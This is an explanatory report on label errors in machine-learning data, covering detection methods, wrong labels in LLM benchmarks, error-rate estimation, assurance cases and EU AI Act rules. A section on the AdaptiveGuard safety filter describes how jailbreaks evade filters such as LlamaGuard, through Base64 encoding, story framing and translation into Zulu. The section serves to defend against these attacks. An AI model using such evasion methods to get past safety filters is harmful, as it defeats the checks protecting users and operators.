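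Nahum and colleagues applied the random control to correction as well as removal. They took the training examples whose labels differed from those their language models gave, and either removed them or switched them to the models' label. For comparison, they made the same changes to random examples. Both changes helped when the models' confidence was high, with gains of up to 4% averaged over five training runs, while changing random examples brought no such gain. Switching labels worked better than removal.

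### A checklist for a fair comparison

1. Test on real errors as well as injected ones, and state how people found them. If they checked only one detector's flags, expect the results to favour that detector.
2. To build new reference labels, combine the top of every detector's list with a random sample. Reviewers should label the mixture without seeing the given labels or knowing which detector chose each example.
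3. Make the random sample large enough to estimate recall. A thousand of the company's messages would contain about 50 errors, which pins down a recall of 60% only to within about 14 points either way.
4. Record disputed labels separately from errors, and report how often the reviewers agreed.
5. Report the error rate, average precision, and precision at a realistic budget. Add AUC if the comparison covers datasets with different error rates.
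6. Use the same underlying model and the same data for every detector, since a stronger model can account for the whole gain.
7. Include held-out loss and a current language model that reads the text with the labelling rules. Add a new detector to this toolkit and choose among the methods on validation data, as Kantamneni and colleagues did for sparse autoencoders.
8. Set cut-offs and other options without looking at the final test labels, and count any clean labels used for this as part of the cost.
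9. If retraining is part of the test, compare with no removal and with random removal of the same number from each class. Repeat it over several training runs and use a test set with carefully checked labels.

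## Wrong labels in test sets

Suppose the company keeps another 10,000 labelled messages out of training and uses them to choose between two classifiers. If 5% of those labels are wrong, both classifiers' scores will be wrong too, and the better classifier may get the lower score.

### Why a perfect classifier scores 95%

With two classes, a classifier agrees with a label when both are right or both are wrong. If a is the classifier's true accuracy, e is the share of wrong labels, and the two kinds of mistake are independent, then

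measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If classifier A is right on 98% of messages, its measured accuracy is 0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.05 = 93.2%. Classifier B, which is right on 95%, scores 90.5%, and a perfect classifier would score 95%. The label errors keep A and B in the correct order but shrink the gap between them from 3 points to 2.7, because they multiply every gap by 1 − 2e, where e is the label error rate. If the company knows e, it can calculate the true accuracy as (measured − e) / (1 − 2e).

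When the answers are free text, a wrong answer rarely matches a wrong reference answer. The second term is then close to zero, and the score is about a(1 − e). If 30% of the reference answers are wrong, even a perfect model scores about 70%.

### A classifier that has learned the annotators' mistakes

Now suppose the company fine-tuned B on labels from the annotators who also labelled the test set, and B learned to treat complaints phrased as questions as "not a complaint". B repeats 400 of the 500 wrong test labels and makes 100 mistakes elsewhere, so its true accuracy is still 95%. But it matches 9,400 of the correct labels and 400 of the wrong ones, so it scores 98%. A still scores 93.2%, almost five points lower, although it makes 200 mistakes and B makes 500.

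If r is the share of the wrong labels that a classifier repeats, then

measured accuracy = a + e(2r − 1)

A classifier that repeats more than half of the wrong labels therefore scores higher than it should. Wrong labels can shift the gap between two classifiers by at most 2e. With 1% wrong labels, the limit is 2 points, so B could never overtake A. With 5%, the limit is 10 points, and wrong labels could account for any smaller measured lead.

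### Ten well-known test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. Crowd workers checked the labels that confident learning flagged, or a sample of them in the two largest datasets. On average, 51% of the flagged labels were wrong, which implies that at least 3.3% of all labels were. The estimate was 1.1% for 20news, a set of online discussion posts, and 3.9% for Amazon reviews. As with the film reviews, some of these errors are probably label variation, because no majority of workers agreed on a label for 430 of the 732 Amazon reviews counted as errors in the sample.

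The researchers studied classifier rankings only on images. Correcting the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, barely changed the overall order of 34 classifiers, but it changed their order greatly on the mislabelled photographs alone. On those photographs, NASNet, a large network, ranked first by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first.

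Part of this reversal is unavoidable, because a classifier that matches the wrong label on a photograph can't also match the corrected one. But that doesn't explain why larger networks matched the wrong labels more often. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that these networks are better at learning annotators' systematic errors, or that their designers had tuned them on the same faulty test labels. To simulate a noisier test set, the researchers deleted correctly labelled photographs. Once mislabelled photographs made up 9% of the set, up from 2.9%, ResNet-18 was more accurate than the larger ResNet-50 when scored against the corrected labels.

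### Audits of language-model benchmarks

Researchers have since found much higher error rates in benchmarks for language models. The labels in these benchmarks are usually reference answers to difficult questions or programs that test the model's work, so checking them often takes an expert.

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions from specialists in many fields. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts review every question and used repeated answers from several models as supporting evidence. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and couldn't settle 689. Some repairs changed only an answer's explanation, which doesn't affect scores. Seven models gained 30 to 40 points on the text questions whose wording or answer they had repaired.

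FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026).

SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix faults in real software. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 138 of its 500 problems, chosen because the model o3 didn't solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 82 of the 138 (59.4%) had serious flaws. Those 82 make up 16% of the benchmark, and the audit didn't cover the benchmark's other 362 problems.

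| Benchmark | Faulty items | Scores after correction | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 46% repaired, 28% unsettled | 7.8 to 11.5 points higher | Same order for seven models |
| FrontierMath | 42% | Higher for all models | Similar |
| MedAraBench (Arabic) | 18.2% | 9.3 points higher on average | Essentially unchanged |
| SWE-bench Verified | At least 16% | 9.9% higher, in a separate audit | Some changes |

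The FrontierMath scores come from Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and the Arabic results from *Jais 3* (2026). Removing faulty questions from the Arabic tests raised stronger models' scores more than weaker models'. On MedAraBench, one model gained 14.3 points, while a small model with 1.2 billion weights gained 1.1. The formula predicts this, because a more accurate model loses more points to wrong labels.

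*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest study, and it includes the separate audit of SWE-bench Verified. A language-model agent inspected 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and found major faults in 25.7% of the tasks, from 13% in mathematics to 42% in safety and alignment. These faults include unclear instructions and broken test programs as well as wrong answers. Human reviewers fully confirmed 73% of a sample of 56 major faults, so the true share of faulty tasks may be closer to a fifth. The agent also missed 7 of 21 problems that the maintainers of one coding benchmark had fixed independently.

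Even when the reference answer is correct, the grading program may fail to recognise an equivalent answer. In one physics benchmark, a model answered P/(3√6) and the reference answer was √6P/18. The two are equal, but the program gave the model no credit.

Correcting wrong labels usually leaves model rankings unchanged when the errors hurt every model similarly, but there are exceptions. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* describes a study that flagged questions that unusually many models got wrong. After one benchmark was revised, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third lowest to second place.

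### Finding wrong answers from a panel of models

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, developed this idea further. A hard question with a correct reference answer should be easier for stronger models. If the reference answer is wrong, stronger models should match it less often than weaker ones. Their method uses only the models' answers:

1. Record whether each of 114 models matches the reference answer on each question.
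2. Estimate each model's ability, θ, from the questions that better models tend to get right.
3. For each question, fit a curve for the chance that a model of ability θ matches the reference:

   P(match) = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

Here e is the base of natural logarithms, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the chance changes with ability, c is the chance for very weak models and d is the chance for very strong ones.
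4. Fit the curve once with d = 1 and once with d = 0. Flag the question if d = 0 fits the answers better.

The method flagged 874 of 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks. Of the 200 most suspicious, excluding those with no clear best answer, 95% had wrong reference answers. Simply counting how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the reference gave 91.5%.

These figures are not fully independent of the method. GPT-5.4 supplied the verdicts by combining the judgements of several strong models, and the method also detects disagreement from strong models. Removing GPT-5.4 from the panel barely changed the ranking, but the other models may share its biases. The method can't distinguish a wrong reference from a question on which strong models all make the same plausible mistake. It also needs many models. With only seven, precision among the 100 most suspicious questions fell from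 98% to 71%.

### Why internal signals help less here

The area under the margin and dataset cartography need a record of training, so they can't be used on held-out examples, which the model doesn't train on. Methods that compare an example with its class would work on the company's test messages, but not on a benchmark question whose answer is "37 degrees", because it has no class and so no class mean or neighbour vote to check it against.

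Held-out loss can find many errors in a test set, but it is unsafe when the model used to compute the loss is also being tested. Suppose the company cleaned the test set by deleting the 500 messages on which B had the highest loss. B disagrees with 200 labels, and with two classes those 200 messages must have the highest losses. The cleaning would delete all 200, and B would score 100% on the rest.

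Pre-training can also make wrong labels harder to find, because a model may have memorised a public benchmark's wrong answers, which then have a low loss. Balepur and colleagues (2026) audited 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and found that questions leaked into training data tended to raise accuracy.

Skywork-Reward V2, a reward model in the panel study, may be an example. It agreed with the suspected wrong labels in preference benchmarks 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. Land and Bikel think its developers may have trained it on the benchmark's data or tuned it too closely to the benchmark. They couldn't tell which, because its training data isn't public.

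A model's stated confidence gives a little information about whether a test question is faulty. When Zhai and colleagues repaired faulty question wording, models' average confidence on those questions rose by 1.8 to 11.1 points out of 100. These gains are small, and a model can also have low confidence on a difficult question that has no errors.

### Checking only the answers that models get wrong

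Reviewers often save time by checking only the questions a model got wrong. This finds labels that unfairly lowered the score, but not those that unfairly raised it. The company's two classifiers show when this matters. The table assumes that reviewers never make mistakes and that A's mistakes are independent of B's.

| Labels used for scoring | A (truly 98%) | B (truly 95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 93.2% | 98.0% |
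| Corrected after reviewing each classifier's own disagreements | 98.1% | 99.0% |
| Corrected after reviewing every message on which A or B disagrees with the label | 98.1% | 95.1% |

Checking only A's disagreements with the labels gives almost the right score for A, because A repeats only 10 of the 500 wrong labels. The same procedure makes B's score less accurate, because B's 400 copied mistakes match the labels and so nobody checks them.

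Real corrections also change grades in both directions. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) tested 16 systems that turn questions into database queries. Correcting the reference queries changed an average of 16.4 answers per system from wrong to right and 8.0 from right to wrong. Checking only the answers marked wrong would have nearly doubled the apparent gain. Twelve of the systems scored higher overall, and the rankings changed.

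The largest reported gains come partly from checking only the questions a model got wrong. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists reviewed questions from six benchmarks. Of the 202 physics questions used from Humanity's Last Exam, they reviewed only the 98 that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt, and nobody reviewed the other 104. The physicists judged 86 of the 98 questions faulty and attributed four of the other failures to the grader and eight to the model. Removing the 86 left 116 questions and raised the model's score from 47.3% to 78.7%.

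The physicists checked the model's failures, so an ambiguous question was removed only if the model guessed the wrong meaning. This selection may favour that model, even if every removed question was flawed. GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 grew from 0.3 points to 3.0 on these questions.

Ansari and colleagues also had experts review all 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, which covers condensed matter physics, regardless of the models' answers. They repaired 29 and removed one. GPT-5.6 Sol's score still rose from 61.0% to 87.2%, so the original benchmark understated its ability. Its lead over Claude Fable 5 shrank from 7.5 points to 2.0, but on CritPt, which was also reviewed this way, its lead grew. The evidence that choosing questions for review based on the models' answers favoured GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore weak.

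Regrading can also be one-sided. *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (2026) used a language model to recheck answers to questions about images, but only those already marked wrong, so scores could only rise. On one dataset they rose by an average of 9.2 points, though the two closest models were only 1.4 points apart before regrading.

### Safeguards

The model used to find errors should not be one of the candidates or have learned from the same annotators' labels. In the table above, A exposes nearly all of B's copied mistakes because A learned none of them. A model from another company is a reasonable choice, although it may share some of the candidates' mistakes.

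Reviewers should also read a random sample of the messages on which the model and the label agree, without seeing either answer. B agrees with 9,800 of the labels, and 400 of those are wrong. A sample of 500 would contain about 20 errors, enough to show the company that B's score is too high. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* recommends reviewing such examples last because they are the least likely to contain errors. This order is efficient, but a team that runs out of time before reaching them will miss the errors that the model shares with the labels.

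In ImageNet, experts found problems with 41% of the labels that confident learning had flagged and 16% of those it hadn't. This raised the estimated error rate from 6% to about 20%, although in more than half of the problem cases among unflagged labels, two labels applied to the photograph. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), which corrects a benchmark about long documents, reports that its corrections come only from questions that one system answered confidently and got wrong, so the overall error rate is unknown.

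Test sets need a review because user reports can miss most of the errors. Before auditing FrontierMath, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed a rate of 10% to be cautious, according to its *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. The audit found errors in 42% of the problems.

Corrections need version numbers, because scores from before and after a correction aren't comparable. Epoch AI published a dated list of how many problems it had corrected and removed, and kept the first version available. In *Every Benchmark is Broken*, Gabor argues for small updates that fix faults and leave the other tasks alone, so that developers only have to rerun their models on the tasks that changed. The company should rescore every candidate on the corrected labels, including those it has already rejected. It should also have someone check the corrections,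 since Balepur and colleagues found that earlier repairs to multiple-choice benchmarks introduced new faults, such as questions with several correct answers.

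## Data checks in the assurance of large-scale classifiers

The company knows from a careful test how well its classifier handled one set of past messages. It now wants the classifier to sort every message that arrives, about a million a month, and needs reasons to believe that it will keep working. In safety engineering, *assurance* means justified confidence in a claim about a system. An *assurance case* sets out the claim, the evidence for it and the argument connecting them.

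The claim has to be specific enough that it could turn out false. The company might claim that, over the next six months, the classifier will give at least 95% of incoming messages the correct label under the written rule and will recognise at least 90% of complaints. The second target matters because a fifth of the messages are complaints, so a classifier could reach 95% overall while missing a quarter of them. A classifier that just met both targets would still mislabel 50,000 messages a month, including 20,000 complaints.

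Four smaller claims support this one, and a different data check bears on each:

| Supporting claim | Data check | How the claim could still fail |
|---|---|---|
| The training labels are good enough | People read a random sample, and a detector finds more errors to fix | Annotators and reviewers misread the rule in the same way |
| The training data cover the messages that arrive | Compare recent messages with the training data | A new kind of message appears after launch |
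| The test score can be trusted | People review the test labels without relying on the classifier | The test messages are older than the live ones |
| The company notices unfamiliar messages in use | Test a detector on kinds of message left out of training | An unfamiliar message looks like an ordinary complaint |

The test score is the main evidence that the classifier works, because it measures accuracy directly. If the score is reliable, the company can tolerate some wrong training labels, since any damage they did to the classifier will show up in it. But errors on rare messages barely affect the score. If only 15 of the 10,000 test messages concern recalled products, the classifier could get all 15 wrong and lose only 0.15 percentage points of accuracy. For those messages, the company has to rely on checks of the training data.

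The check on coverage needs no labels. Suppose an out-of-distribution detector has a cut-off that 95% of familiar messages pass, and it flags 12% of last month's messages. If they were all familiar, it would flag about 5%. If the detector catches every unfamiliar message, their share is (0.12 − 0.05) / 0.95, or about 7%. The true share is higher if the detector misses some.

### Estimating the error rate

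The company can't use a detector's ranked list to work out what share of its 10,000 training labels are wrong. Reviewers found 300 errors among the 1,000 messages that the detector ranked most likely to be mislabelled, but the 30% error rate in that group can't be applied to the other 9,000, which the detector ranked as less suspicious. The 300 errors show only that at least 3% of all the labels are wrong, which is a lower bound like the one from the label-swap audit.

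A random sample can answer the question, because every message has the same chance of being in it. Suppose reviewers check 400 randomly chosen labels and find 20 errors. The best estimate is 5%, and a standard formula, the *Wilson interval*, gives the range of rates that fit the sample:

interval = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of errors in the sample, n is its size, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With 20 errors in 400, the interval runs from 3.3% to 7.6%, or about 330 to 760 wrong labels. If the company repeated the sampling many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

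The interval narrows slowly as the sample grows. Reading four times as many labels and finding 80 errors in 1,600 gives an interval of 4.0% to 6.2%, about half as wide. A sample with no errors doesn't prove that the full dataset has none. If 1% of the labels were wrong, a sample of 300 would still contain no errors about 5% of the time.

The interval covers the luck of the draw but not the reviewers' own mistakes. If reviewers catch a share c of the wrong labels and wrongly reject a share f of the correct ones, then with a true error rate of e

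measured rate = e × c + (1 − e) × f

With e = 5%, c = 90% and f = 2%, the measured rate is 6.4%. More than a quarter of the apparent errors would be correct labels. The company can estimate c and f by having its best experts recheck part of the sample, and then solve for the true rate:

e = (measured rate − f) / (c − f)

When few labels are wrong, rejecting even a small fraction f of the correct ones can add many errors by comparison. A reviewer who is too quick to reject disputed labels can double a low error rate.

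### Combining the sample with a detector

The detector and the random sample work well together. After reading the 1,000 flagged messages and finding 300 errors, the reviewers can draw 400 of the 9,000 unflagged ones at random. If 9 of those are wrong, then

estimated errors = 300 + 9,000 × 9/400 = 503

The interval for 9 errors in 400 is 1.2% to 4.2%, so the unflagged messages contain roughly 110 to 380 errors and the whole dataset 410 to 680. The sample of unflagged messages is also needed to estimate the detector's recall. The detector found 300 of about 503 errors, or 60%, with a plausible range of 44% to 74%.

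This plan takes 1,400 readings. A simple random sample of 1,400 messages with 70 errors would give a slightly narrower interval for the error rate, 4.0% to 6.3% instead of 4.1% to 6.8%. But the company would have found only 70 errors to correct, compared with 309 under this plan.

A company that wants only the error rate can use the detector differently. It reads 100 random messages from the flagged thousand and 300 from the other 9,000, then weights each group by its size:

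error rate = 0.1 × share wrong among flagged + 0.9 × share wrong among unflagged

With 30 errors in the 100 messages and 7 in the 300, the estimated error rate is 5.1%. This estimate is about as precise as one from 600 messages chosen completely at random. The gain in precision comes from putting the messages most likely to be wrong in their own group, so it grows with the quality of the detector. A bad detector makes the estimate less precise, but the estimate stays unbiased because the messages read in each group are a random sample of that group.

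### Error rates by class and by group

A single rate can hide very different ones. In the earlier example of class-dependent noise, 20% of real complaints have the wrong label and 1.25% of the other messages do, which averages 5%. A random sample of 400 would contain about 80 complaints and 320 other messages:

| True class | Errors in the sample | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 16 of 80 | 20% | 13% to 30% |
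| Not a complaint | 4 of 320 | 1.25% | 0.5% to 3.2% |

The two intervals are far apart, so even this small sample shows that the claim of recognising 90% of complaints is much more doubtful than the claim of 95% overall accuracy.

Small groups of customers need their own samples. If 3% of messages come from people writing in their second language, a random sample of 400 will contain about 12 of those messages. Three wrong labels among the 12 would give an interval of 9% to 53% for the group's label error rate, which is too wide to be much use. The company could instead draw 200 messages from that group and weight them by their true 3% share in the overall estimate.

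The company also has to know who is in the group. Language is easy to detect, but ethnicity, health and religion are *special categories* of personal data under European law, and companies generally may not process them. The EU's AI Act makes an exception for finding and correcting bias. At first the exception covered only developers of systems the Act classes as high-risk, but an amendment of July 2026 extended it to other developers and to organisations that use AI systems. The developer has to show that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. It also has to restrict access to the personal data and delete it once it has corrected the bias.

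### How many wrong labels are too many

A label error rate is useful once the company knows what rate it would accept. The acceptable rate depends on how much wrong labels reduce accuracy, which researchers measure by adding label errors to training data and testing on clean data.

The study closest to the company's task comes from Intel. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) fine-tuned Laya, a model with about 395 million weights that reads a message and a question with a list of possible answers, such as which department should handle a support ticket. A language model wrote the 2,818 training messages to fit given answers, then answered the question for each one without seeing the intended answer. The researchers kept a message only if the two answers matched.

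They replaced some of the labels in two ways. Random errors could be any wrong answer. *Confusable* errors always used the wrong answer that models trained on clean labels found most tempting, so that login problems became password problems. They then tested each model on 1,065 unaltered messages:

| Errors in the training labels | Accuracy | Change in points | Average confidence minus accuracy |
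|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 86.9% | | +6.6 |
| 10%, random | 86.7% | −0.2 | −4.6 |
| 20%, random | 83.5% | −3.4 | −12.3 |
| 20%, confusable | 79.4% | −7.4 | −7.2 |
| 40%, random | 78.1% | −8.7 | −24.3 |

Random errors at a rate of 10% did no detectable damage, although the interval around −0.2 extends to −1.7. Confusable errors did more than twice as much damage as random ones at the same rate. Each noisy result comes from a single training run, but the drops at 20% and 40% are far larger than the differences between repeated runs on clean data.

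Khan and Misri also found that the 2,818 messages with 20% random errors were about as useful as 1,100 clean ones, and with confusable errors only as useful as about 450. Deleting the 548 messages with randomly wrong labels would have left 2,270 clean messages, and a clean set of 2,108 scored 87.0%, so a perfect detector could have recovered the whole loss by removing messages. Real detectors also remove correct labels, and half the data with 20% random errors lost 5.6 points, so mistakes in filtering hurt more when there is little data to begin with.

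A second study used a two-class task, like the company's. Li and Sen (2026), in *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, trained three language models to classify reviews as positive or negative after flipping some of the labels. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | No flipped labels | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million weights) | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
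| Qwen2 (0.5 billion) | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |

Llama-2 did better with 30% of its labels flipped than with none, so differences of a few points in this table may be chance. Every model's drop at 40% is much too large to be chance. With two classes, labels that are 50% wrong carry no information, and 40% is close to that. Typing errors in the reviews changed accuracy by less than half a point, even when 40% of the training reviews had them.

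Suppose the company will accept losing one point of accuracy to wrong labels. Khan and Misri summarise their runs as a loss of 2.0 points for every 10% of random errors and 3.7 points for every 10% of confusable ones. The threshold would then be 5% for random errors or 2.7% for confusable ones.

The company should use the stricter figure. Random errors are relatively harmless when there are twelve possible answers, because they are spread across the wrong ones, but with two classes there is only one wrong answer to give. People's mistakes also follow patterns. When Khan and Misri asked an independent language model to label the 1,065 test messages, it disagreed with 37 of the labels. On questions with a choice of answers, 16 of its 33 disagreements named the confusable answer, compared with about 9 expected by chance.

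The company's sample gave an interval of 3.3% to 7.6%, which is entirely above 2.7%, so the labels fail. Correcting the 300 errors that the detector found would leave about 200, or 2.0%, but the true figure could still be as high as 3.8%. The company would have to read a larger sample of unflagged messages to rule that out. Because the test uses the top of the interval, a dataset passes only if the sample shows that its error rate is low enough. A fresh dataset would pass with at most four errors in a sample of 400.

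Automatic correction probably wouldn't be enough. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels*, repaired labels in six image and text datasets by blending them with a model's predictions. This removed about 25% of the errors on average, and more where errors were common. A 25% cut would lower the company's label error rate from 5% to 3.75%.

These thresholds come from a straight line fitted to a few runs on messages written by a language model, with synthetic errors. They also cover only average accuracy. If 450 of the 500 complaints phrased as questions have the wrong label, the classifier may lose only a few points overall and still miss nearly every complaint of that kind. The company therefore also needs a limit on label errors for each class and each important group. Test labels need a stricter limit than training labels because their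 errors change the score directly.

### Sending unfamiliar messages to people

After launch, the company can use an out-of-distribution detector to send unfamiliar messages to staff instead of letting the classifier decide. At a million messages a month, the choice of cut-off depends largely on how many messages staff can review. The detector in the earlier example flagged 95 unfamiliar messages and 495 familiar ones in every 10,000, so staff would receive 59,000 messages a month. At a minute each, reviewing them would take almost 1,000 hours, enough work for six full-time people. Letting 99% of familiar messages pass instead of 95% would cut false alarms from 49,500 to 9,900 a month, but the detector would miss more of the unfamiliar messages.

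Many companies also send staff the messages on which the classifier is least confident. Wrong training labels can disrupt this. In Khan and Misri's experiment, randomly mislabelling 10% of the training data left accuracy almost unchanged but turned an overconfident model into an underconfident one. With a fixed cut-off, such as 80% confidence, an underconfident model would send staff many more messages that it had classified correctly. Part of the effect may come from Laya's trainer, which adjusts the model's confidence using a slice of the same mislabelled training data.

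A random sample is also useful after launch. If staff label 400 randomly chosen live messages each month and the classifier gets 20 wrong, the interval for its accuracy is 92.4% to 96.7%, which neither confirms nor refutes the claim of 95%. If it gets 96 wrong out of the 2,400 messages labelled over six months, the interval is 95.1% to 96.7%, which supports the claim. So a classifier has to be about 96% accurate for six months of checking to show that it is at least 95% accurate.

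### Drift

*Drift* is a change over time in the messages or in the correct labels for them. The company can follow the share of messages that its detector flags, the share that the classifier calls complaints, and the error rate in the monthly sample. Each can move without the others:

| What happens | Flagged share | Predicted complaints | Errors in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new product gets an unusual name | Rises | Steady | Steady |
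| A batch of kettles is faulty | Steady | Rises | Steady |
| The company starts to count late parcels as complaints | Steady | Steady | Rises |

Internal signals can't reveal the last kind of drift, because the messages look the same as before and only the rule has changed. The company needs fresh labels to detect it. It also needs to recheck the old training labels, some of which are now wrong under the new rule.

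With a million messages a month, a statistical test will detect changes too small to matter. In a week of 250,000 messages, chance usually moves the flagged share by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so a rise from 5.0% to 5.2% is almost certainly real but probably unimportant. It makes more sense to set alarms by the size of the change, such as a rise of one percentage point, and to have someone read a sample of the newly flagged messages before anyone retrains the classifier.

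### Updating a safety filter from flagged inputs

Flagged messages can also become new training data. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested this for a filter that blocks unsafe requests to a chatbot. The toll-road operator Transurban, which runs a chatbot for drivers, took part in the research. Such filters can miss *jailbreaks*, which are requests disguised to get past them, for example by encoding the request or wrapping it in a story. LlamaGuard, a widely used filter, caught 72% of a set of plainly worded unsafe requests but only 12% of the same requests encoded in Base64.

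AdaptiveGuard works as follows:

1. Fine-tune GPT-2, a small language model, to classify requests as safe or unsafe. During training, also show it 17,176 jailbreak prompts as examples of unfamiliar input.
2. For each new request, average the tokens' hidden states in the second-to-last layer and calculate the Mahalanobis distance to the nearer of the two classes.
3. Flag the request as unfamiliar if the distance is above the 99th percentile for the training data.
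4. Use each flagged request to update a small set of added weights, leaving the original weights unchanged.

In a test with 1,050 jailbreaks of ten types and 954 ordinary requests, the detector caught 95.5% of the jailbreaks, and 96.8% of the requests it flagged were jailbreaks. The researchers then simulated an attack of each type, updating the filter on one request at a time. The filter reached its best performance against an attack after a median of two updates, compared with four for LlamaGuard. Its F1 on ordinary requests stayed at about 85%, compared with 80% for the better LlamaGuard model. A single filter that learned all ten attacks in turn blocked every held-out jailbreak.

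These results are promising, but the simulation left out the hardest part of live use because its updates used only requests already known to be jailbreaks, with the correct label "unsafe". Based on the reported figures, the detector also flags about 3.5% of ordinary requests. If one request in 1,000 is a jailbreak, a million requests would produce about 955 true alarms and 35,000 false ones. Only 2.7% of the flagged requests would be jailbreaks, so a filter trained to treat every flagged request as unsafe would learn mostly from wrong labels. People have to label the flagged requests, or at least a good sample of them, before the filter trains on them.

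The filter may also learn to block the language or format of an attack rather than its unsafe content. One of the ten attacks translates the request into Zulu. All the Zulu test requests were unsafe, so a filter that blocked everything in Zulu would get a perfect score on them, but it would also block harmless requests from Zulu speakers. The company's complaints classifier could fail in the same way if it trained on a few flagged German messages that all happened to be complaints. Adding harmless messages in the same language or format to both the updates and the tests would expose the problem.

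Message length may also explain part of the detector's success. The researchers trained the filter on requests shorter than 100 characters, to match Transurban's traffic, whereas many jailbreaks are long templates.

### What developers publish about their labels

Outsiders can judge a filter like this only if its developers describe the labels used to train it. In published accounts, developers mostly explain who or what produced the labels. Meta reported that its red team, specialists in provoking bad behaviour from models, labelled the roughly 14,000 examples used to build the first Llama Guard. WildGuard's developers had GPT-4 label most of their training data and checked a sample against human judgements. Anthropic trains its "constitutional classifiers" largely on text that language models wrote from a list of permitted and forbidden content, so each label records what the model was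 told to write.

When a model is asked to write examples of a given class, the labels can also be wrong, because the model may write something else. Khan and Misri made their data in a similar way and filtered them with a second reading, but an independent model still disagreed with 3.5% of the test labels. Agreement between two models can't show how many of those labels are wrong. It would be more useful to disclose the labelling rules and the error rate that people found in a random sample, with its confidence interval and the rate for each class.

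### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act will soon require developers of *high-risk* systems to justify the quality of their data. These systems include those for uses such as hiring, credit and policing, and safety components of regulated products. The rules would cover a classifier that sorts job applications, but probably not one that sorts customer complaints.

The current text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page requires training, validation and test data to suit the system's purpose and adequately represent the people it is meant for. The data must also be complete and free of errors "to the best extent possible". Developers must manage how they collect, label and clean data, state what the data are supposed to measure, look for harmful biases, and identify gaps. The Commission's summary on the same page omits "to the best extent possible" and describes the data as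 "free of errors". The summary has no legal force, and no large dataset would meet its stricter wording.

Article 10 therefore covers the company's supporting claims about training labels, coverage and the test set. The fourth, about monitoring in use, comes under a separate part of the Act.

The rules don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly, though systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The amendments did not change the wording on errors, but they moved the permission to process sensitive data for bias checks into a new Article 4a.

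One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. The law presumes that a system complies if its developer follows an official *harmonised standard*. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, European standards bodies had published only one such standard by then, on quality management systems. A standard on datasets is in preparation, and according to an abstract from the German standards body, DIN's *Artificial Intelligence*, it will include metrics for correctness, relevance, completeness and representativeness. Until it appears, developers have to decide for themselves what "the best extent possible" means and defend their decision.

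### ISO/IEC 5259 and AMLAS

The international series ISO/IEC 5259 already covers data quality for machine learning, and European bodies are considering it for adoption. Part 1 gives the vocabulary and an overview (CEN/CENELEC, *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-1*, 2024). Part 3 sets requirements for managing data quality but defines no detailed process, methods or metrics (CEN/CENELEC, *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-3*, 2024). Part 4 gives a general framework that includes the labelling of training data (CEN/CENELEC, *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-4*, 2024). A company could follow such a process faithfully and still have 5% of its labels wrong, so a well-run process is only indirect evidence that the labels are correct.

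AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method that researchers at the University of York published in 2021, comes closer to the company's assurance case. They designed it for safety-related machines and divided the work into six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. At each stage, developers produce evidence and fit it into a written argument. For the data stage, they set requirements for relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance, check the datasets against them and record the results. They also keep verification data separate from development data.

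The company's accuracy requirement might be that no more than 2.7% of training labels are wrong, which it would test by checking that the upper end of a 95% interval for the error rate does not exceed that limit. The relevance and completeness requirements would lead to the coverage check, and the balance requirement would lead to reporting complaints and other messages separately.

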